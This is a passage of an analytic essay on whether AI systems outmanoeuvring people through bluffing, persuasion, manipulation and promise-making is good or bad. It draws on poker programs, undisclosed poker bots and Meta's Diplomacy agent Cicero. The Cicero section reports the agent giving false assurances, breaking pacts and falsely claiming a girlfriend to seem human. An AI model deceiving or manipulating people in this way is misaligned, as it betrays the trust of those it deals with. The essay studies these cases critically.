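# Whether It Would Be Good or Bad for AI to Outmanoeuvre People in Social Strategy

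## What social strategy is, and three questions about mastering it

Social strategy means choosing what to say and do based on how you expect other people to respond. It includes bluffing, bargaining, building alliances and persuading. Until recently, people had only each other to contend with. Some AI systems now beat skilled people at some of these activities, and may eventually beat them at most. Whether that would be good or bad depends partly on what social strategy involves, most of which can be seen in an ordinary sale.

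Suppose Ruth is selling a nine-year-old hatchback and would take $5,500 for it. Daniel, who has come to look at the car, would pay up to $6,500. Neither knows the other's figure. Economists call the $1,000 gap the surplus. Any price inside it leaves both of them better off than no sale, and the haggling decides how much of it each gets. Ruth asks for $7,000 and falsely says another buyer is coming at four. She hands over the service records. She promises to replace a cracked wing mirror before Daniel collects the car. She has noticed a child seat in the car he came in, so she talks about the side airbags. Daniel frowns at the tyres and says $5,800 is the highest he can go.

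Both have bluffed, which means acting to make their position look stronger than it is. Ruth has also offered evidence, made a promise and read her buyer. Most adults do all of these things without having names for them.

Outmanoeuvring people means reliably getting one's way against them, while they try to get theirs, through better social strategy rather than force. If Ruth gets $6,400 out of Daniel, he may simply have been tired. If she sells a hundred cars to buyers who came to bargain, and takes most of the surplus on nearly all of them, she outmanoeuvres her buyers. The same standard applies to a machine, so one hand of poker or one donation proves very little. Being outmanoeuvred is not necessarily harmful. At $6,400, Daniel still gets the car for $100 less than the most he would have paid. Whether he has a complaint depends on how Ruth got that price, and perhaps on whether he ever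 had a fair chance of doing the same to her.

### Persuading, deceiving, manipulating, coercing

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess. Ruth's service records are evidence of this kind, because Daniel can read them, ring the garage and decide that they prove less than she thinks.

Deception is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. None of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* requires a false statement. Ruth could deceive without one by parking over the oil stain on her drive, or by saying, truthfully, that the car has never been in for an engine repair, when the reason is that she ignored the garage's advice to book one. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement meant to mislead. They disagree about silence. R. M. Chisholm and T.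 D. Feehan count it as deception to let someone go on believing a falsehood or remain ignorant of a truth, while others hold that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them.

Daniel's claim that $5,800 is the highest he can go is an even harder case. Thomas Carson argues that a speaker lies only when he warrants the truth of what he says, in effect promising that it is true. Two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, and expect it of each other, make no such promise, so by Carson's definition neither lies. Roy Sorensen defines lying as simply asserting what one does not believe, and is more willing to call such statements bald-faced lies. But if Ruth has never sold a car before and takes Daniel at his word, he has deceived her by anyone's definition. Much therefore depends on what the listener expects, and people have no settled custom yet for how far to trust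 a machine's "final offer".

Manipulation can be provisionally defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Suppose Daniel hesitates, and Ruth sighs that she has given up her whole Saturday for him. He feels guilty and buys the car. Ruth hasn't lied or hidden anything, but her lost Saturday is no reason for him to own that car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten everyday tactics like this, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether what unites them is bypassing reason, trickery, pressure or nothing at all. Plenty of influence also seems innocent even though it offers no evidence. Wearing a smart suit to an interview, for example, reveals little about how a candidate usually dresses, but hardly anyone would call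 it manipulation.

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The standard example, used in Kiener's *Coercion*, is the robber's "Your money or your life". A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Telling the two apart requires a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the debate, called the baseline. It can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. If Daniel tells Ruth "Drop the price or I leave", refusing puts her back where she was before he arrived, so this is ordinary bargaining. "Drop the price or I break your windows" is a threat by either baseline. Blackmail is harder to classify. Daniel may be entitled to tell the tax office about Ruth's undeclared income, but some theorists hold that tying the report to the price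 of a car makes the proposal illegitimate anyway. Someone who gets their way by force or the threat of it, as the robber does, has not outmanoeuvred anyone, because this takes no particular skill.

An act can fit one of these labels without being wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and Marcia Baron defends a view that allows two kinds of exception. Sometimes the presumption against manipulation does not apply, as with misdirection in a game, and then there is nothing to regret. At other times it applies, but something more important overrides it. An interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden may be acting rightly, but it would still have been better to get the answer without manipulation. Similarly, there may be nothing to regret when an AI bluffs in a card game, but there is when it manipulates people for their own good,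 even if they do benefit.

### Strategic and communicative action

One objection to socially masterful machines is that social life as a whole could become an exercise in optimisation, with every remark chosen for its effect. The idea comes largely from *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), a two-volume work by the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026).

Habermas distinguished two ways of getting people to act together. In strategic action, each person treats the others as factors to influence for his or her own success. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives an example in which A appeals to B's desires and fears to get B to do what A needs. B goes along to gain something or to avoid what A threatens, and need not think A's project worthwhile. In communicative action, people talk to reach an understanding that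 each can accept for reasons, and they cooperate because they agree that the goal is worthwhile. Ruth and Daniel's haggling is strategic. If Ruth and her brother had first discussed whether to sell their late father's car, each ready to be convinced by the other, that conversation would have been communicative.

In the communicative case, a speaker implicitly claims that what they say is true, right or appropriate to say, and sincere, and undertakes to give reasons if asked. The hearer can accept or reject any of these claims. If Ruth's brother says that their father would have wanted them to keep the car, she can reply that this is false, that it is unfair to bring up now, or that he does not believe it himself.

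Habermas accepted strategic action in some parts of life. He thought that large societies need areas where people may pursue their own success within legal limits, and markets are his main example. Money lets buyers and sellers trade without agreeing about what is worthwhile. He objected when money and administrative power take over areas that depend on agreement, such as family, neighbourhood and school, and he called this the colonization of the lifeworld. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example of private hospitals whose staff have no moral qualms about turning away patients who cannot pay, because they see only an economic transaction.

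Applying this to AI is a reasonable extension of Habermas. A system that adjusts its wording until the listener does what its owner wants would choose reasons only for their effect. Claudia Mills described human manipulators the same way, as people who care about reasons as "causal levers" and for whom a bad reason can work as well as a good one. If people used such systems for their apologies, courtships and political arguments, they would bring the attitude of the car lot into those parts of their lives too.

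The distinction has drawn many objections, and not all of them can be answered. Several critics, including Joseph Heath, point out that people who act strategically need not be selfish and can cooperate stably. Hans Joas objected that every area of life contains many types of action, which seems plainly right, since parents bargain over bedtimes and some car dealers volunteer a car's faults. Habermas also claimed that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech, because a deceiver succeeds only if the hearer assumes an honest attempt at understanding. This is persuasive about deceivers, but most commentators agree that it does not establish the claim about strategic speech in general. Heath thinks a better argument can establish it, while Uwe Steinhoff thinks communicative speech depends on strategic speech.

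The remaining contrast is between two attitudes, and both can occur in one conversation. This contrast is enough to state the worry about optimisation, but the overlap weakens that worry, because skill at predicting people can serve understanding as well as replace it. A good mediator, for example, plans every sentence around how two angry people will hear it, so that they can reach an agreement that both accept on the basis of reasons.

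### Ability, use and distribution

Arguments about socially skilled AI often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether it is bad for a machine to have this ability at all. A locksmith who can open every door in town may never have burgled anyone, and most towns are content to have one because licences, police and the locksmith's own limits keep that power in check. Without those checks, the residents would live under what political philosophers call domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not that power is used. A system that could talk anyone into anything might dominate people in this sense even if it behaved perfectly.

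Another question is whether it is bad to use the ability, and in which ways. The answer depends partly on whether the use involves persuasion, deception, manipulation or coercion. Good aims do not settle the question, since Klenk (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that influence meant to improve someone's health or learning may still be manipulative. Klenk adds that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves.

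The usual definition of deception and many definitions of manipulation require an intention, so they are also hard to apply to machines. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a conversational system he was testing, was sentient, though Google had no wish to persuade him of that. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes this case and, because of such cases, defines AI persuasion without requiring intent. Some philosophers would say that a machine without intentions cannot manipulate, while others would say that it can in a looser sense. Another proposal defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the influence shows them any reason to do what one wants. This definition suits machines best, because one can check whether designers took such care without settling what, if anything, goes on in the system's mind.

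The remaining question is whether it is bad that some people have this ability and others do not. Burtell and Woodside expect AI to shift persuasive power towards whoever has AI expertise, money and personal data. If governments bar companies from using persuasive AI, the advantage may pass to states and criminals. But AI could also help people with little power, who have often had to get their way indirectly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggested that manipulation by prisoners may be a low-key way of fighting back. An AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf, could bargain for a nervous buyer like Daniel as well as any dealer's bargainer, and he would not have to resort to tricks.

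Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If everyone had an equally good AI manipulator, the inequality would disappear, but people would all be manipulating each other. If an AI persuader were scrupulously honest but only one political party could afford it, its methods would be unobjectionable, but there would still be a serious objection to that party alone having it.

As of late 2026, AI is ahead of people in some tested settings and not clearly ahead in others. It beats the best human players at poker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. In some tests of text persuasion, AI does better than people. The evidence on bargaining against people is mixed. These results also come from different kinds of system. Language models,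 which are trained on text and can hold a conversation, do the persuading, while a poker program may be unable to write a sentence. No test has yet shown one system outmanoeuvring people across social life, so the case for or against such mastery has to draw on narrower examples.

Nine of them are useful because each isolates an issue that is mixed with others in Ruth's driveway. Poker players have consented to bluffing, and players of the board game Diplomacy make promises as part of the game. A marketplace of AI negotiators raises the question of fairness between unequal agents, and contests with champion debaters and fundraisers raise the question of truth. The main issue in experiments on manipulation, including one on Reddit, is concealment. Conversations that talk people out of conspiracy beliefs test whether a benefit to the person justifies the influence, and an AI mediator tests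 whether strategic skill can produce real agreement. An imagined adviser that could persuade anyone, but never abuses that ability, isolates the issue of power held but not used. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI and the companies' own policies show how far written rules can make these distinctions.

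## Poker: bluffing by calculation, and what it did to human play

Poker players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player has two private cards and combines them with up to five face-up cards that everyone shares. Anyone who will not match a bet has to fold, giving up any claim to the pot, the money bet so far. If two or more players remain after the last round of betting, they show their cards and the best hand wins. A player with bad cards can therefore still win by bluffing, which means betting enough to make everyone else fold. Computer programs now play this game better than the best professionals. They calculate how often to bluff, without studying anyone's face.

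### Why a good player has to bluff

Suppose Ruth and Daniel, from the car sale, are playing each other and have reached the last round with $100 in the pot. Ruth is equally likely to have the best possible hand or nothing. Daniel's hand is in between, so he wins if she has nothing and loses if she has the best hand. Ruth can bet $100 or show her cards. If she bets, Daniel can call by putting in $100, or fold.

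If Ruth bets only when she has the best hand, Daniel will eventually notice and fold whenever she bets. She then wins the $100 pot in about half the hands, which averages $50 a hand. If she bets every time, Daniel should call every time. She wins $200 with each good hand, the pot plus his $100, and loses $100 with each bad one, so she again averages $50.

She does better by bluffing some of the time. Daniel risks $100 to win $200 when he calls, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. For a pot P and a bet B, the break-even share of bluffs, b, satisfies b(P + B) = (1 − b)B, which gives b = B/(P + 2B), or 100/300 here. Ruth bluffs that often by betting all 50 of her good hands and 25 of her 50 bad ones. She then averages $75 a hand whether Daniel always calls, never calls or calls at random.

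Daniel can protect himself in a similar way. A bluff wins P for Ruth if he folds and costs her B if he calls. If he calls a share c of her bets, her bluffs break even when (1 − c)P = cB, so c = P/(P + B), which here is one half. If he called less often, she could gain by bluffing more, and if he called more often, she could gain by never bluffing. When Ruth bluffs and Daniel calls at these rates, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so these are equilibrium strategies.

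Neither rate depends on the other person's character. Ruth needs to know the size of the pot and of the bet, not whether Daniel is timid or stubborn. She also needs to choose her bluffs in a way he cannot predict, for example by tossing a coin whenever she has nothing. Bigger bets allow more bluffing. If she bet $1,000 into the same $100 pot, 48% of her bets could be bluffs, and Daniel should call only one time in eleven.

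This safe strategy doesn't always win the most. If Daniel never folds, Ruth would average $100 a hand by never bluffing, instead of $75. But once she stops bluffing, he can start folding, and she is back to $50. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the first program to beat top professionals at the two-player game with unlimited bets, wrote that any competitive strategy must include bluffing, but that always bluffing would be a bad strategy.

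A bluff of this kind may not deceive an opponent who understands it. If Daniel knows the arithmetic, then when Ruth bets he correctly believes there is a one-in-three chance she has nothing. He may still guess wrong on a particular hand, but she hasn't given him a false belief about how she plays. She has only prevented her bets from revealing her cards. She would still deceive a novice who took a big bet as a sign of a strong hand.

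### Libratus and Pluribus

The full game is much larger than Ruth's last bet. Two-player hold'em with unlimited bets has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, therefore started from a simplified version that treated almost identical hands and bets as the same. Using no records of human play, it played this version against itself over and over, at first randomly. At each decision it estimated how much better the other options would have done, then chose the better ones more often. During a real hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached, starting no later than the third round of betting. Overnight, it worked out responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that its strategy did not yet cover.

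In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. The professionals split a $200,000 prize pool according to how well they did. Libratus beat all four, by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand). *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual winnings at around five per 100 hands. The professionals also had some help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Brown's recollection that at the end of each day they received a list of the cards Libratus had held in every hand, most of which a human opponent would have kept hidden.

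Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can be exploited in return. It won anyway because its human opponents played far enough from equilibrium to lose.

Its successor, Pluribus, played the more common six-player game, which is harder in theory as well as in practice. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns going first. With three or more players there is no such guarantee, and in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* Brown and Sandholm aimed only to build a program that would beat good players. Pluribus also learned by playing itself, using eight days of computing that would have cost about $144 to rent. Before each decision in the later rounds, it calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold,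 so that its actions would not reveal its actual hand.

In 2019 the researchers reported a test in which Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. At the stakes used, that was about $480 per 100 hands, which Brown told Science News is roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won on average. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, because luck affects the result more over 10,000 hands than over 120,000, but both results meet the standard for outmanoeuvring people. Pluribus used a fixed strategy that did not adjust to how any particular opponent played.

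### Language models at poker

Libratus and Pluribus were specialised programs. Language models know about poker mostly from what people have written about it, and testing them shows whether a general system can bluff well too. In February 2026 Google DeepMind added poker to Game Arena, a public site where AI models compete at games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) explains that it did so because real-world decisions are rarely based on complete information.

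*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models that played 900,000 two-player hands between them. The researchers told each model to play close to equilibrium and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. To reduce the role of luck, they dealt every set of cards twice with the seats swapped. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and its smaller GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both finished well ahead with very different styles. Facing an opening raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 12%.

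These margins are much bigger than Libratus's, but the models won them from each other. Provost and colleagues found that even the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, lost to a program that plays close to equilibrium, by 16 big blinds per 100 hands. This was still a great improvement on GPT-4, released three years earlier, which lost 136, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 occasionally misread the suits of its own cards. It also made Ruth's first mistake on a larger scale. In some situations it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. The program does not adapt to its opponents and so did not exploit this habit, so the test probably understates the weakness.

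Neither test included human players, and newer models may well do better. Game Arena also has a version of Werewolf, a party game in which two hidden killers try to convince the other players that they are innocent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first at Werewolf but lost money at poker. At least in these models, bluffing at poker and lying in conversation seem to be different skills.

### What poker players agree to

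Poker players agree to be bluffed. Misleading people usually wrongs them because they were entitled to expect honesty, but poker players don't expect honest bets, and they all want the freedom to make dishonest ones. A bluffer therefore breaks no understanding, which is why Marcia Baron could treat misdirection in a game as nothing to regret. This argument applies however skilled the bluffer is. A beginner who loses to a champion may be annoyed but has no grounds for complaint, and it is hard to see why losing to a program that bluffs even better would be different.

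The Libratus match fits this argument almost perfectly. The four players were adults who knew what they were playing, were each guaranteed $20,000, and hoped to win. People also play chess against grandmasters with no real prospect of winning, because they have agreed to a chance to try, and they get one. This answers a possible objection, which is that people accept being bluffed partly because they can bluff back, and that this right had little practical value against Libratus.

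Online poker for money is a harder test. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) describes a group of mathematically gifted students in Siberia, who became known as Bot Farm Corporation, and how their software beat human players and made large profits. The group also absorbed rivals and sold franchises, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), the journalist Kit Chellel said that anyone who has played poker online has probably faced a bot without knowing it.

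The bots' bluffs are the same in kind as Ruth's, so if the consent argument covers hers, it covers theirs. The concealment that matters is hiding that a player is a bot, because someone who agrees to be misled about an opponent's cards has not agreed to be misled about whether the opponent is a person. An article in *Wired*, quoted in Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots*, argued early on that players come online for a fair contest against other humans.

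A defender of the bots could argue that online players already accept knowing little about each other. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Russian Bots Are Upending the World of Online Poker* (2024) opens with a human professional who plays anonymously on several sites and makes his living by beating weaker players. He doesn't have to warn them how good he is. If that is acceptable, the defender could argue, it shouldn't matter that another expert is a program.

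It matters partly because sites ban bots. Poker Academy, a training site, reports that a representative of the operator WPT Global confirmed bans and said that refunds to players usually take three months or more. People deposit money expecting these rules to hold, and anyone who runs a bot breaks them. Even without a rule, players reasonably count on human limits. Human experts are scarce, get tired and can play only so many tables, so an amateur will usually meet other amateurs. Someone with a good program can run hundreds of copies all night, so amateurs could face expert play far more often than they agreed to.

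If a site labelled its bots and let people choose whether to play them, the consent argument would apply again, however good the bots were. Few hobbyists would probably choose to play them. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) summarises Chellel's finding that hobbyists are already tiring of losing and leaving, although the professionals' winnings and the sites' fees depend on their money. Highly skilled bots can therefore ruin a game even when they wrong none of its players. Brown and Sandholm kept Pluribus's code private because people play poker commercially. Some writers argue that bluffing is acceptable in business as it is in poker, but it is much less clear in business who has agreed to what.

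### How solvers changed the professionals

Professionals responded to the programs by studying with them. A solver is a program that computes near-equilibrium play for a situation the user describes, including the pot size, each player's remaining money, the bets allowed and the hands each player might hold. The answer usually appears as a grid of 169 squares, one for each type of starting hand, coloured to show how often to raise, call or fold. A player who loses a large pot can look up the situation, see how the solver would have played those cards and every other hand, and practise until the answer comes easily.

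Players who bluff by calculation plan for all the hands they could have, not just the one they hold, because the right number of bluffs depends on the whole set. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown said that professionals now all use bots for training and that supplying them is a big industry. Brown builds such programs, so he may be exaggerating when he says "all", but companies such as GTO Wizard do make a business of supplying them.

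The clearest change in human play is the greater use of the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. By Brown's account, professionals used to bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole of it, or perhaps one and a half times the pot when feeling adventurous, and much bigger bets were the mark of a bad player. Libratus sometimes bet everything it had into a pot of $100 or $200, and an opponent with the second-best possible hand might take five minutes to decide what to do. The arithmetic of Ruth's $1,000 bet explains why. Nearly half of such bets can be bluffs, so an opponent learns very little from the bet, and a wrong call is extremely expensive. Brown recalls that the professionals said after the match that they would use overbets more, and high-stakes players now do.

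Darren Elias, one of the two professionals who played alone against copies of Pluribus, said that its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which human players also try to do. "Most people just can't," he added, in a statement that Smithsonian Magazine reported. Pluribus also confirmed the conventional view that players should rarely enter a pot by merely matching the big blind, but it often opened a round with a bet after calling in the previous round, which most players had considered a mistake.

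### Whether mastery reduces social life to optimisation

The worry is that what happened in poker could happen elsewhere, not that people play better poker. If calculation beats intuition, people who want to get their way will calculate, and others will have to follow, until they treat colleagues, voters and perhaps friends as a solver treats a hand. This is Habermas's concern about strategic action spreading beyond its proper place, with a machine speeding it up. It combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that people copy the machine, that they come to see each other as objects to predict, and that what can be scored crowds out what can't.

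The best-documented effect of game-playing programs on human players is that they gave them new ideas, although there is also a fear that poker players will all end up playing alike, since they copy solvers that give everyone the same advice. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players were traditionally taught to use the third or fourth. Commentators at first suspected that the operator had made a mistake. Dharna and colleagues report that professionals went on to study the opening patterns of AlphaGo's successor, and cite a 2023 study which found that human play had improved as players broke with tradition. Poker gained the overbet in a similar way, after players had neglected it mainly because of the kind of player who used it.

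People also copy programs selectively. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues about learning from a program called Diplodocus. He adopted its willingness to abandon home territory for safer ground, but not its boldest opening. He suspected that the opening would bring better results on average, but he was uncomfortable with the risk of throwing away a game that might otherwise go well. This suggests that people can learn from an optimiser and still decide how much to optimise their own play.

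Not everyone finds this enrichment consoling. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player would now rank below something nobody could beat. Being the best had been part of why he played. The loss is real, but it doesn't mean the game has been reduced to calculation, and many people still enjoy Go without any hope of being the best at it.

The claim that people will see each other as objects to predict draws on an idea from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In the 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson observed that people normally respond to each other with gratitude, resentment, hurt and forgiveness. These responses make sense only towards someone who can answer for their behaviour. People can also adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and regard a person as someone to manage, treat or train. A nurse may take this attitude towards a delirious patient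 who throws a cup. If everyone took it towards everyone else, both resentment and friendship would disappear.

Poker supports this claim less than one might expect. Players were predicting their opponents long before computers. Someone who watches for a trembling hand, or remembers that Daniel bets wildly after a loss, is looking for the causes of behaviour in order to profit from them. An equilibrium player doesn't need to predict anyone. Ruth's one bluff in three would be the same against Daniel, a champion or a machine. If solvers have changed how players see each other, they have probably made players less interested in each other, which is also a loss at a table where people used to come for the company.

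Systems designed to exploit habits fit Strawson's description better. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues revealed both players' cards after every hand so the models could learn each other's tendencies faster. A company that holds years of someone's messages could give an AI system the same advantage over that person.

Strawson thought that people can take the objective attitude for a while, to relieve the strain of involvement or out of curiosity, but cannot keep it up for long or towards everybody. This is a good reason to doubt that poker players will start treating their families as opponents. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because the people who use them don't have to keep up the attitude themselves. Someone who has an agent write a difficult letter to a sister, choosing each sentence for its predicted effect, may feel as warmly towards her as ever, since the system does the predicting.

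The claim about scoring comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who calls the problem value capture. People with rich, somewhat vague values enter a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and start to be guided by the number. Someone who takes up walking to feel better ends up walking to reach 10,000 steps. A poker solver can provide such a number by showing how much money each decision lost on average compared with the best one. A player who loved the talk, the nerve and the occasional absurd gamble could come to care mostly about reducing that number.

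But poker players always kept score by counting their money, so solvers made an existing measure more exact rather than imposing a new one. Nguyen also defends games, arguing in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that clear goals are part of their value because players can adopt them for an evening, care about them intensely and then stop. The harm comes when people cannot stop caring about the goals, or when an institution attaches points to something that was never a game. Professionals who live on their winnings face the first danger, though they did before solvers too.

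Friendship lacks nearly everything that made the calculation possible in poker. Ruth could work out her bluffs because the pot and the bet were sums of money and her gain was Daniel's loss. Friends have no such sums to work with, they mostly gain or lose together, and each values the other partly for not choosing words for their effect. A machine therefore cannot compute the best way to be a friend and can only optimise a substitute, such as how quickly someone replies or how long they keep talking. Nguyen's worry applies more strongly here than in poker, because the substitute would be a new score and people might well start to live by it.

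Politics is somewhere in between. Elections have a winner and an exact count, one candidate's gain is usually another's loss, and campaigns tested slogans on sample audiences long before language models existed. The kind of calculation that won at poker could plausibly help one campaign beat another. But bluffing was excusable at poker because the players had consented to it. Most of the people campaigns try to sway are not players and have not agreed to be bluffed, and they have to live with the result whether or not they vote.

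## Diplomacy: alliances, promises and betrayal

The board game Diplomacy relies heavily on promises between players, whereas poker players bluff but have little reason to make promises. Each of seven players controls a European power in the years before the First World War, and the first to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Then everyone writes orders for their armies and fleets and reveals them simultaneously. An attack fails if the defender has as much support as the attacker, so players often need another player's unit to back an advance, and they spend much of their talks negotiating this support. The rules don't enforce these agreements, so France can promise to help England into Belgium and then invade England instead.

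People who play Diplomacy accept the risk of betrayal, as poker players accept bluffs. But betrayal can hurt in a way that a bluff doesn't, because the betrayer first asked for the victim's trust.

### How Cicero tied its words to its plans

In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI agent that played the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation, about as well as strong human players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to suit them.

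Cicero's planner first predicted what every other player would do that turn. It started from what people usually do in a similar position after a similar conversation, learned from records of online games. It then shifted the prediction towards moves that would benefit that player. If Italy promised something that would hurt Italy, the planner gave the promise less weight, and Cicero had no separate lie detector.

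Next, the planner chose Cicero's best move against those predictions and, for the player it was talking to, the plausible move most useful to Cicero. The language model turned this pair of moves into a message. For example, if the plan was to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the message might ask that player to support the move. Filters then blocked nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages likely to lower Cicero's score, such as one that revealed an attack to its target. Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message, and it played its latest plan when time ran out.

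The researchers tried to make Cicero honest in two ways. They tied its messages to the move it currently planned. They also trained the model that linked words to moves on a "truthful" set of games, which left out the 5% of turns in which players were most likely to have lied. They found these turns by estimating how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint like "you lied to me last turn" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

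Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points per game, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

Meta did not tell these opponents that they were playing a machine until after the experiment. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also worried that the test would be unfair if players knew, because players in an earlier experiment, without conversation, had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. The league result therefore shows only how well Cicero did among people who thought it was human. The league also limited talk to five minutes per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the short time helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

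### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed records of its games and called it an expert liar. They pointed out that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it at the time and then to keep it. They found cases where Cicero failed to meet each requirement.

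In the most serious case Park and colleagues describe, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argued that a change of plan could not explain the assurance to England, because Cicero had already agreed to the invasion when it gave it. Cicero also agreed with England to keep troops out of a shared zone, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia, and when the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. After being offline for ten minutes, Cicero said that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

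The claim about a girlfriend was false, but probably not part of any plan. The language model had learned from nearly 13 million messages between human players, and it copied their small talk. Brown and colleagues knew about this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", to reduce it. The remark could still mislead the player about whether they were talking to a human, which Meta was concealing.

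The North Sea episode is harder to excuse, though two gaps in Cicero's design could have produced it. The planner chose moves only for the current turn. Cicero's messages about later turns relied on a guess at what a human player would do, so a promise about next season was not based on a plan. In a small test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them. Giving assurances this carelessly would be reckless rather than scheming, but it would leave England just as vulnerable.

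Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A system can do this without having beliefs or intentions of its own, so they avoid the question of what Cicero intended. The word "systematically" makes their case harder to establish, because a handful of conversations proves that Cicero sometimes misled people, but not how often.

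### When the plan changes after the promise

A bargain from Meta's own examples helps distinguish lying from promise-breaking. Cicero, playing as Germany, was at war with France, which had taken Munich. Cicero offered peace in return for Munich and Holland. France asked for Liverpool and for Germany not to attack London. Cicero agreed, and France said it would leave Munich in the autumn.

Suppose that a minute later Russia offers Cicero some help that makes London an attractive target, and Cicero changes its plan to attack London. It has not lied, if lying means asserting what one doesn't believe, because it planned to leave London alone when it agreed to. But if it attacks, it breaks a promise. People who promise sincerely still break their promises if they change their minds and don't follow through. If Ruth promises to replace the wing mirror for Daniel and fully intends to, but drops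 the idea when she discovers that it costs $200, she still owes him a mirror even though she didn't lie to him.

It seems too generous to say that Cicero has done neither. A defender could argue that everyone knows agreements in Diplomacy don't bind, so perhaps agreeing to terms only reports a present plan. But France gives up Munich because it takes the answer as more than a forecast that could change with the next message. The Russian player demanded an explanation from Cicero, and people don't usually demand one for a forecast that turns out wrong. A promise in Diplomacy is still a promise, though probably a weaker one than outside the game, since every player knows the temptation to break it.

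It is less clear that Cicero could make a sincere promise at all. People who make a promise normally treat it as a reason to act, even if a better offer comes along. Cicero's design contained only a weak version of this. It chose the move *a* with the highest value of *u*(*a*) + 0.003 × log *τ*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is the share of the points it could expect and *τ*(*a*) is how likely a human player would be to make that move after the same conversation. The second term penalises moves that people would be unlikely to make. If people would attack London after such a deal only a hundredth as often as they would leave it alone, the penalty for attacking is 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would therefore attack if doing so raised its expected share of the points by more than 1.4 percentage points, about a tenth of what an average player gets. The penalty also depends on how people play,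 not on whether a move breaks a promise, so it protects promises only where people usually keep theirs.

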